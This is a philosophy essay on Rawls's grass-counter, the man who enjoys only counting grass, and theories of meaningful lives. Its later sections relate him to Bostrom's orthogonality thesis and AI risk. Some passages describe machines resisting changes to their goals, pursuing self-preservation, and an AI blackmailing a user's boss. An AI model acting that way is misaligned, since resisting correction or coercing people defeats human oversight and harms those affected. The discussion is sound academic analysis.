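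The idea that fulfilment means fulfilling one's nature suits the grass-counter better than Taylor's Sisyphus, whose desire came from outside. Rawls says it is the man's nature to enjoy counting and nothing else. But a person's nature might include his abilities as well as his inclinations. The man has a gift for mathematics, which he uses for two hours a day without pleasure, so whether he fulfils his nature depends on which part we mean. He is also free to do other things, but none would fulfil him if fulfilment requires enjoyment.

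Wolf asks what is so good about acting according to one's nature, and whether it matters if that nature is peaceful or belligerent. She allows that realising one's potential may be in one's interest, but sees no obvious reason why it should make one's life meaningful. Someone who did something wonderful that was unconnected with his nature would surely add meaning to his life too.

Smith (2006), in *Is that all there is?*, rejects Feinberg's claim that fulfilment can keep an absurd life from being tragic. He also argues that human life in general may well be absurd, an idea Feinberg thought incoherent. If it is, absurdity is not an objection to the grass-counter's life in particular.

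It is hard to deny Feinberg's point that the grass-counter is better off living near lawns than in a desert, where his nature would be just as absurd and he would also be miserable. But this may only be because he enjoys counting grass, and a hedonist could give that explanation without mentioning fulfilment.

### Copying out *War and Peace*

Wolf treats meaning as a third kind of value in a life, besides happiness and morality. When she visits her brother in hospital or struggles to get a philosophy article right, she acts out of love for her brother or for philosophy, and does not think she is doing what is best for herself or what duty requires. On her account, such love gives a life meaning when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", that is, when the object deserves the love and the person can act on it.

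Wolf tests her account on people who love the wrong things. One smokes marijuana all day, another centres their life on a pet goldfish, and a third is the copyist of *War and Peace* mentioned earlier. The novel's greatness alone cannot give the copyist's life meaning, because Wolf also requires people to engage positively with a valuable thing, for instance by creating, protecting or honouring it. Before printing, a scribe who copied a rare manuscript might have saved it from being lost. The copyist does the same work, but his book is widely available in print. The worth of an activity can therefore depend on circumstances, and counting grass would have some worth if a botanist needed the count.

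The person must also care about whatever makes the activity worthwhile. Wolf supposes that Sisyphus, without knowing it, scares away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. If he does not care about the people there, she sees no reason to call his life more meaningful. So she rejects what she calls the Bipartite View, which requires a life to be fulfilling and to contribute to something of independent value, even if the two are unconnected.

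The grass-counter loves counting, and his mathematics may be worth doing, so he could perhaps satisfy both parts of the Bipartite View at different times of day. For Wolf, the activity he loves must also be the worthwhile one. Neither activity would therefore give his life meaning, because he does not love the mathematics and the counting is not worthwhile.

She also distinguishes fulfilment from pleasure. To find something fulfilling, she thinks, we have to see it as good in some way that doesn't depend on us. Eating a perfectly ripe peach is a pleasure, but few people would call it fulfilling. She can imagine only two ways rolling stones might fulfil Sisyphus. The drug might make him see something in the task that isn't there, or it might dull his mind until he no longer notices how futile the task is. Either change would make him content but leave his mind worse than before.

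Neither description seems to fit Rawls's man. He is clever enough to solve difficult problems, and he may know that his totals are useless. Perhaps he enjoys counting as other people enjoy peaches. He would then have no illusions about counting, but it would not fulfil him in Wolf's sense.

Wolf thinks people have reason to want meaning because they tend to look at their own lives from the outside and need to think well of what they see. Engaging in something of independent worth can also comfort people troubled by how small they are in the universe. The grass-counter may never have thoughts like these. If so, he lacks something Wolf believes is worth having, but he doesn't miss it.

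Wolf would not tell the grass-counter to stop. She says pleasure is a perfectly good reason to do something harmless, as long as it does not crowd out every significant opportunity for meaning. A man who could come to love music loses such opportunities if he spends all his time counting grass, but the limited counter, who can enjoy nothing else, seems to have very few to lose.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in a comment in Wolf's book, doubts that the kind of objective value she wants exists. He worries that Wolf might have to tell one of his students that her love of riding was meaningless, since riding horses in circles does nothing for anyone else. Haidt would rather explain meaning by what he calls vital engagement. The student had studied the history of horses and made most of her close friends through riding. Her interest tied her to a tradition and a community, whereas few people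 build their lives around racing lawn mowers in this way.

Wolf replies that nobody has the authority to declare what is valuable, and that people can be wrong about it. She adds that value can grow around an interest that had none at first. Trying to throw a ball through a hoop while other people get in the way is not especially valuable, but basketball has given people skills to master and friends to play with. Grass-counting could develop in the same way if enough people took it up, and even the limited counter might then have a skill that others admired.

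### Meaning that depends on what a person wants

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks we can explain why these lives seem meaningless without appealing to objective worth. Her *Desire and Meaning in Life* starts with people who willingly accept more pain than pleasure. An ultra-marathon runner spends years in frequent pain and thinks finishing races is worth it. A baseball fan suffers through decades of defeats and says it was all worthwhile when her team finally wins the World Series.

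Arpaly proposes that something makes a person's life meaningful *to that person* if its presence increases the net satisfaction of their intrinsic desires even when it significantly worsens their balance of pleasure over displeasure, which she calls their Pleasure Balance. Intrinsic desires are desires for things as final ends. She excludes those we share with mice, such as the desire for air, and requires the person to be aware that they have the thing they wanted.

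The baseball fan is a difficult case for Wolf, because a victory for one team is not objectively valuable. Wolf can point out that being a fan connects people with their neighbours. Arpaly would reply that the fan wants a win for her team, not a connection with her neighbours or a boost to the local economy.

Arpaly agrees that counting grass could not make life meaningful to a broadly normal adult. Such a person has no powerful desire to count grass, and a life of counting would frustrate many of his strong desires. He wants some kind of relationship with other people and some mental challenge, and he hates extreme monotony. But Arpaly can imagine a neurologically very unusual person who deeply desires to count, does not find it monotonous and has few other desires that it disrupts. She sees no reason to deny that this person could find meaning in counting grass. She compares him to respected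 academics who study how many prime numbers there are. Since there are infinitely many, a better comparison would be with those who study how many lie below a given number, but this correction does not affect her point. Something can only be interesting to somebody, and prime numbers interest more people than blades of grass do.

Rawls does not tell us enough about his man to know whether he meets Arpaly's condition. On her view, pleasure in general does not add meaning, and pleasure is all Rawls says the man gets from counting. We would have to know what he does when counting stops being pleasant. Suppose it begins to sleet when he is halfway through a square. If he packs up and waits for a day when he will enjoy himself, counting seems to be only a pleasure for him. If he stays for three wretched hours because he wants to finish the square, and would do so again, counting is much more like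 the runner's marathons.

We would also have to know that he is right about himself. Arpaly thinks people often misjudge their own desires. One of her characters has lived without romance for so long that he assumes he no longer wants it, until he falls in love. A real person who seemed to want only to count grass might well be making this mistake, but Rawls's stipulation about the grass-counter's nature makes it much less likely that he is.

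Arpaly and Wolf therefore agree about nearly everyone who might take up counting, but disagree about the rare person whom it really suits. Arpaly's account explains why we would be suspicious of him if we met him, but once we are convinced that he has no frustrated desires, she has no further objection. Wolf still objects, because she thinks a person can be mistaken about whether what he loves is worth loving.

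### Cracks in the pavement

Arpaly says her view is closest to that of the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who accepted that even Hitler could have had a meaningful life. In his 1982 essay "The Importance of What We Care About", Frankfurt considers someone who cares a great deal about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement. Frankfurt thinks this person has made the cracks important to himself by caring about them, so a careless step can now spoil his morning. His mistake was to give this importance to something that was not worth caring about, and telling him that the cracks are not important would miss that mistake.

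Frankfurt explains this by asking whether it is important to the person to care about cracks in the pavement, not by saying that pavements have little value in themselves. Caring about something gives a life direction, and some things let a person care more fully and rewardingly than others do. Someone who frets about cracks when he could devote himself to a friend or a craft makes poor use of his capacity to care. Near the end of the essay, Frankfurt suggests that one thing may be more suitable to care about than another simply because the person can care about it and cannot care about the other.

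That favours the grass-counter who can love nothing else. If he gave up grass, he would not turn to something more rewarding, and his days would be empty. Caring about grass is worthwhile for him, although it would be a mistake for a man who could come to love music. Wolf's judgment is the same for both men, because one man's inability to love anything else does not make grass worthier of love.

Frankfurt's criticism could still apply to the grass-counter, because Rawls says only that the man can *enjoy* nothing else, and people can care about things that give them little enjoyment. One of Arpaly's examples is a father who remembers more drudgery than pleasure from raising his children and would still have them if he lived again. The grass-counter might likewise be able to care about a child, or about proving a theorem, without ever enjoying it.

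### One lawn and a whole park

A critic who finds talk of meaning too vague could say more simply that the man never achieved anything. If he counts the way other people stroll, with no total in mind, he has nothing to succeed at. But suppose he sets himself two targets, again with invented figures. One is to count a lawn of 1,500 blades, which takes him an hour. The other is to count exactly the 180,000 blades in a small park, during a cold spell when the grass isn't growing and nobody mows it.

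The park is much harder to count without a mistake than its size suggests. Suppose he makes an average of one mistake for every 10,000 blades, by skipping a blade or counting it twice, and that his mistakes are independent. He will get through the lawn without a mistake about 86 per cent of the time. In the park he should expect 18 mistakes, and his chance of making none is about one in 66 million. He could still get the right total by luck, if he skipped as many blades as he counted twice. When both kinds of mistake are equally likely, this happens about 9 per cent of the time.

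He needs a method to do better, such as dividing the park into 1,800 cells of 100 blades, counting every cell twice and recounting the 36 or so in which his two figures differ. At 18,000 blades a day, this would take a little over 20 days.

In his 2004 article "Welfare and the Achievement of Goals", the philosopher Simon Keller argues that achieving our own goals makes us better off in one respect, even if the goals are crazy or self-destructive. On this view, both counts are good for the man. Keller's view also differs from the desire theory. If a neighbour counted the park first and told the man the total, he might get the information he wanted, but he would have achieved nothing. Keller can also say that the joyless counter gains something when he reaches his target, even if he feels no satisfaction.

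The principle that every achieved goal benefits us does not specify how large each benefit is. If all goals counted equally, the man could do extraordinarily well by making each blade a separate goal, since he would achieve 1,500 goals within the hour. A sensible version of the principle has to weight goals differently, perhaps by the effort they take or how much he cares about them. If goals were weighted by hours of work, counting the grass in the park would benefit him about 240 times as much as counting the grass on one lawn.

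In her 2015 book *Achievement*, Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement has to be difficult, which she explains in terms of effort, and that the person has to bring about the result competently, with enough understanding of what they are doing. She does not require the result itself to be valuable. Bradford thinks difficulty and competence matter because great effort exercises the will and competent work exercises reason, and she regards the excellent use of these human capacities as valuable in itself.

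By this standard, counting the lawn is hardly an achievement for a man who counts all day, although it might be one for a child who has only just learned to count past a thousand. The exact count of the park is a much better candidate, even though the total will be useless by spring. Getting the right total by luck on a single pass would not be the same achievement. And if 20 days of careful counting took him no real effort, even the full method might be long without being difficult. His enjoyment does not settle whether the counting is difficult for him, since climbers enjoy mountains that exhaust them.

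On Bradford's view, the counting frame that the grass-counter considered hiring may make his count less of an achievement if it makes the park easier to count. Oddly, he could apparently achieve more by refusing the frame or by wearing the wrong glasses. A defender can reply that difficulty is only one source of value, and that the grass-counter would do better to use the frame and attempt a larger park.

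On this view, the limited counter has more to hope for than Wolf's account suggests. He cannot learn to enjoy friendship or music, but he can choose the park over the lawn. If Bradford is right, this choice would add value to his life beyond the pleasure of counting.

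## The grass-counter as a model for machines with arbitrary goals

Philosophers who write about artificial intelligence have imagined machines that, like the grass-counter, combine great ability with a pointless end. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes one whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, another that calculates decimal places of pi forever, and a third that makes as many paperclips as it can.

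Bostrom uses these machines to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any intelligence might have "more or less any final goal" (his term for a final end). "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and we can picture intelligence and goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph on which almost every point represents a possible agent. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that could modify itself and badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

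He repeated the thesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage that the blog Afflictor reposts, he says there is "nothing paradoxical" about the sand-counting machine, and that simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human ones. A programmer can easily measure how many digits of pi a machine has stored, but not how much human beings are flourishing. People, by contrast, come by human goals more easily than simple ones. Most of us want company without anyone arranging it, while Rawls had to invent a man who enjoyed only counting.

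### Clever and reasonable

By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis does not imply that it is reasonable to want to count sand. His human example is Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, and needs only that the man might still be very good at planning. A philosopher who believes in reasons independent of desire can accept the thesis and add that the sand-counter has no reason to count sand, even if it does so brilliantly.

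The thesis also does not depend on David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom says it would be enough if an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override everything else. The grass-counter might believe that mathematics was more worthwhile, feel some pull from that belief, and still count grass because he loved counting more.

Bostrom makes this point with Parfit's man, though he could have used Rawls's. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda*, which also considers the moral standing of AI systems, does cite the grass-counter. It uses him as an example of the unusual, imaginary lives about which theories of well-being disagree sharply, though they may largely agree about many real ones.

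### What an imaginary man can support

If intelligence and knowledge were enough to give a person worthwhile ends, we should be able to find a mistake in the grass-counter's reasoning. Rawls's tests reveal none, which is useful support for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But the tests mostly take a person's aims as given, so they were unlikely to rule out counting grass. They show that the man could be instrumentally rational, which is the only kind of rationality the thesis is about.

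The grass-counter also uses little of his intelligence on the lawn. His mathematical work pays for the counting, but the counting itself is easy to understand. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives a case in which people apply their full ability to a pointless task. It imagines an alien offering us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. Similarly, a client could pay the best mathematicians in the country to plan the fastest possible count of the grass in a park, and they might do it superbly while thinking it absurd. But they would be doing it for the money, so we still need an example like the grass-counter to imagine someone wanting the count for its own sake.

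The case cannot show that such an agent is likely, or even that anyone could build one. Rawls thought we would be surprised to meet the man. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly complains that people in the debate over machines move too easily from a theoretical possibility to the conclusion that hostile AI is a serious prospect. Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine whatever goal we choose. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis and relies on more than an imagined character. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe, both as impractical theoretical designs and as physically possible systems.

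Our surprise at meeting the grass-counter would not be evidence against the possibility of a machine with such a goal either. The Aristotelian Principle is a claim about what human beings enjoy, and Rawls suggests that natural selection may explain it. A machine with a different origin need not prefer algebra to arithmetic. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, think that pointless goals seem impossible for a general intelligence because human minds are the only ones we know. They suggest that we call a goal reasonable only if we can imagine a sane human being having it. Rawls makes it easier to imagine a sane man counting grass by saying that he enjoys it, but we can't assume that a machine enjoys anything.

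### Pleasure and totals

Bostrom's paperclip machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Rawls's man may care about his totals, but all we know is that he enjoys counting. Suppose a landowner offers to hire 100 people to count 9,000 blades a day each, on condition that the grass-counter never counts again. Their daily total would be 900,000 blades, 50 times the 18,000 he counts on the schedule used earlier. A machine with the goal of having as many blades counted as possible, no matter by whom, should accept the offer, but the man should refuse because he would lose his only pleasure.

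The man and the machine also have different reasons to protect their goals. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it usually has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them, which he calls goal-content integrity. A machine that wanted only a high count would resist a programmer who tried to give it a love of music, unless music somehow led to more counting. The grass-counter is devoted to grass because nothing else pleases him. If he wants enjoyment, he might gladly take a pill that let him enjoy music, which could weaken his devotion to grass without defeating his purpose.

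The joyless counter, who wants to count and gets nothing from it, is a closer human model for the machine. But if Heathwood's doubts about such a person are right, we have less reason to think this counter possible than any other.

### How much is enough

Both Rawls and Bostrom think we can predict some of what an agent will want without knowing its final end. Rawls's examples are the primary goods, such as income and self-respect. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same means, among them self-preservation. Their lists differ because Rawls needs to know what a just society should distribute, while Bostrom wants to predict how a machine would behave. Rawls therefore includes self-respect, which a sand-counting machine may have no use for.

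The grass-counter needs only modest means. He can count for no more than 16 hours a day, and once he has food, shelter and a pension, extra money does little for him. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible could always use more metal. An agent that wanted only to count the sand on one island might be easier to satisfy, though it would have to decide how to deal with sand moved by the tide.

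Justice also limits what the man may do to protect his count, while Bostrom's thesis places no such limit on a machine. But Rawls's counting principles alone don't limit the man either. We can easily imagine an equally clever grass-counter who steals. Rawls's grass-counter is harmless because Rawls adds justice to his theory, so his harmlessness gives us no reason to expect the same of an agent that is merely good at reaching its goals.

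### Whether anything is good for the machine

Rawls invented the grass-counter to ask what is good for such a person. Bostrom asks what a machine would do, and he can answer without deciding whether counting sand would make the machine better off. A chair can be useful without anything being good for it, and the same might be true of a machine, even one that could plan better than any human.

The theories of well-being discussed earlier differ on whether a machine could benefit from reaching its goal. A hedonist would say that a machine with no feelings could not benefit from anything. On the simple desire theory, it might benefit if having a goal is a way of wanting something. Heathwood would probably compare the machine with his imaginary chess player, for whom winning has no appeal and so no value.

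People also disagree about whether any existing machine has feelings. The Global Priorities Institute suggests that some AI systems may already have moral standing, on some views of what it requires. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that worries about AI systems suffering can be dismissed for now, because these systems have nothing like a living body's constant need to maintain itself.

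### Whether a clever machine would think again

People who find the sand-counter implausible may expect anything so intelligent to wonder whether sand is worth counting. Müller and Cannon (2021) develop this thought into an argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but think it would need substantial new arguments to be credible for general intelligence.

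Müller and Cannon give the example of an adult playing chess with a young child, who may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it and let the child win. They think someone brought up to count grains of sand could likewise think about this goal and revise it. They also imagine a greatly improved program for playing Go. According to the people they are criticising, the program would realise that it could not win if somebody turned it off, but would never realise that some things are more important than winning. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary.

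The grass-counter has general intelligence of the human kind, and Rawls's test requires him to compare counting with the alternatives, yet he still chooses counting. Being able to reflect on a goal therefore does not guarantee giving it up. Müller and Cannon can accept this reply, since they say only that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and *possibly* revise them. They also observe that people often reflect when two goals conflict. The grass-counter has only one pleasure, so he has few conflicts to prompt reflection, and a machine with a single goal might have none.

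Müller and Cannon are thinking mainly of ethical reflection, such as the thought that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Such thoughts might stop a machine from cheating or killing to reach its goal, but it is less clear that they would give a harmless grass-counter a reason to stop counting. That would take a judgment about what is worth doing with one's time, and people who agree that promises should be kept can still disagree about which hobbies are worthwhile.

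The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies to Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goals, and expects that it sometimes would. But the machine needs a standard to decide whether another goal would be better, and while it is deciding, that standard is its current goal. A paperclip machine that considered preserving ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it would usually keep the goal it had.

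Häggström also holds that the Go program can consider any thought, including the claim that killing everyone would have negative utility, other things equal. But if "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, the claim is false, and an intelligent program would reject it. He suggests that people change their goals more easily partly because they are confused about what they want. The closest human equivalent he can think of is a heroin addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the next dose.

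The grass-counter is in some ways a better comparison for Häggström's machine than the heroin addict is, because Rawls's man would choose the counting life as a whole, while an addict may wish he had never touched heroin. But the addict is closer to the machine in his willingness to hurt someone who gets in the way.

Häggström allows that a machine might change its goal for strategic reasons. He imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the paperclip machine unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The machine calculates that obeying will produce more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Miller and colleagues treat such cases as exceptions to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, in which intelligence and goals can be freely combined in any environment. They accept a weaker version,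 in which more or less every combination is possible in some environment. The grass-counter supports at most the weaker version, since he lives where he has access to lawns and clients pay well.

Häggström's argument has a gap, which he admits. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems mattered more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. This reply assumes that a highly intelligent machine could have such a goal and keep it, which is part of what he is trying to show. If there are objective moral truths, and any sufficiently intelligent agent would both discover them and act on them, his reply fails. He doubts that all of this is true, but does not claim to have disproved it.

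Rawls similarly stipulates that nothing feasible would change the grass-counter, so we learn little from the fact that reflection does not change him. A reader who thinks full understanding would change anyone's ends will reject this stipulation, as Lindenfors might reject Häggström's.

### Values as a guide to what matters

Heylighen's main argument, published in August 2026, is that real intelligence cannot work without values. Animals evolved eyes that pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore the rest, instead of first forming a neutral picture of the world and then asking what they wanted from it. He thinks any agent in a complicated world needs a filter like this, because it could never examine every possible course of action. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns a game, has roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences of moves. Philosophers and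 computer scientists call the difficulty of finding what is relevant the frame problem.

According to Heylighen, large language models avoid the problem by learning from human writing, which contains people's values as well as their knowledge. A model asked to maximise paperclip production would look for plausible next steps, which would not include feeding people into the factory. He argues that if a developer forced the model to judge everything by the number of paperclips, it would lose its sense of relevance and become less intelligent.

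This is a good objection to imagining a machine that calculates every step from a single number, but the grass-counter isn't like that. He has ordinary habits and appetites, and he doesn't ask how each bite of breakfast will affect his count. He may still want nothing for its own sake except to enjoy counting. What is relevant depends partly on what someone is trying to do. On the same lawn, he would notice a shadow that hid some of the blades, while a footballer would notice the slope. An agent may need a rich sense of relevance to pursue its final end, but that doesn't mean the end must be worthwhile.

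Knowing what people value is also different from valuing it. The grass-counter could understand that a client was grieving and tactfully postpone a meeting without wanting a friend. Heylighen's own examples suggest that learned values do not always prevent harmful steps. He says an AI trying to save a user's job might look for evidence to blackmail the user's boss, and he recommends further training to prevent this.

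His argument is also mainly about harmful goals. Counting the blades of grass in a photograph harms nobody, so a language model's learned values would give it no reason to refuse the task. Heylighen thinks these models have no goals of their own, so he would say the goal belonged to the user. The model would then be more like the grass-counter when he solves problems for someone else than when he counts grass.
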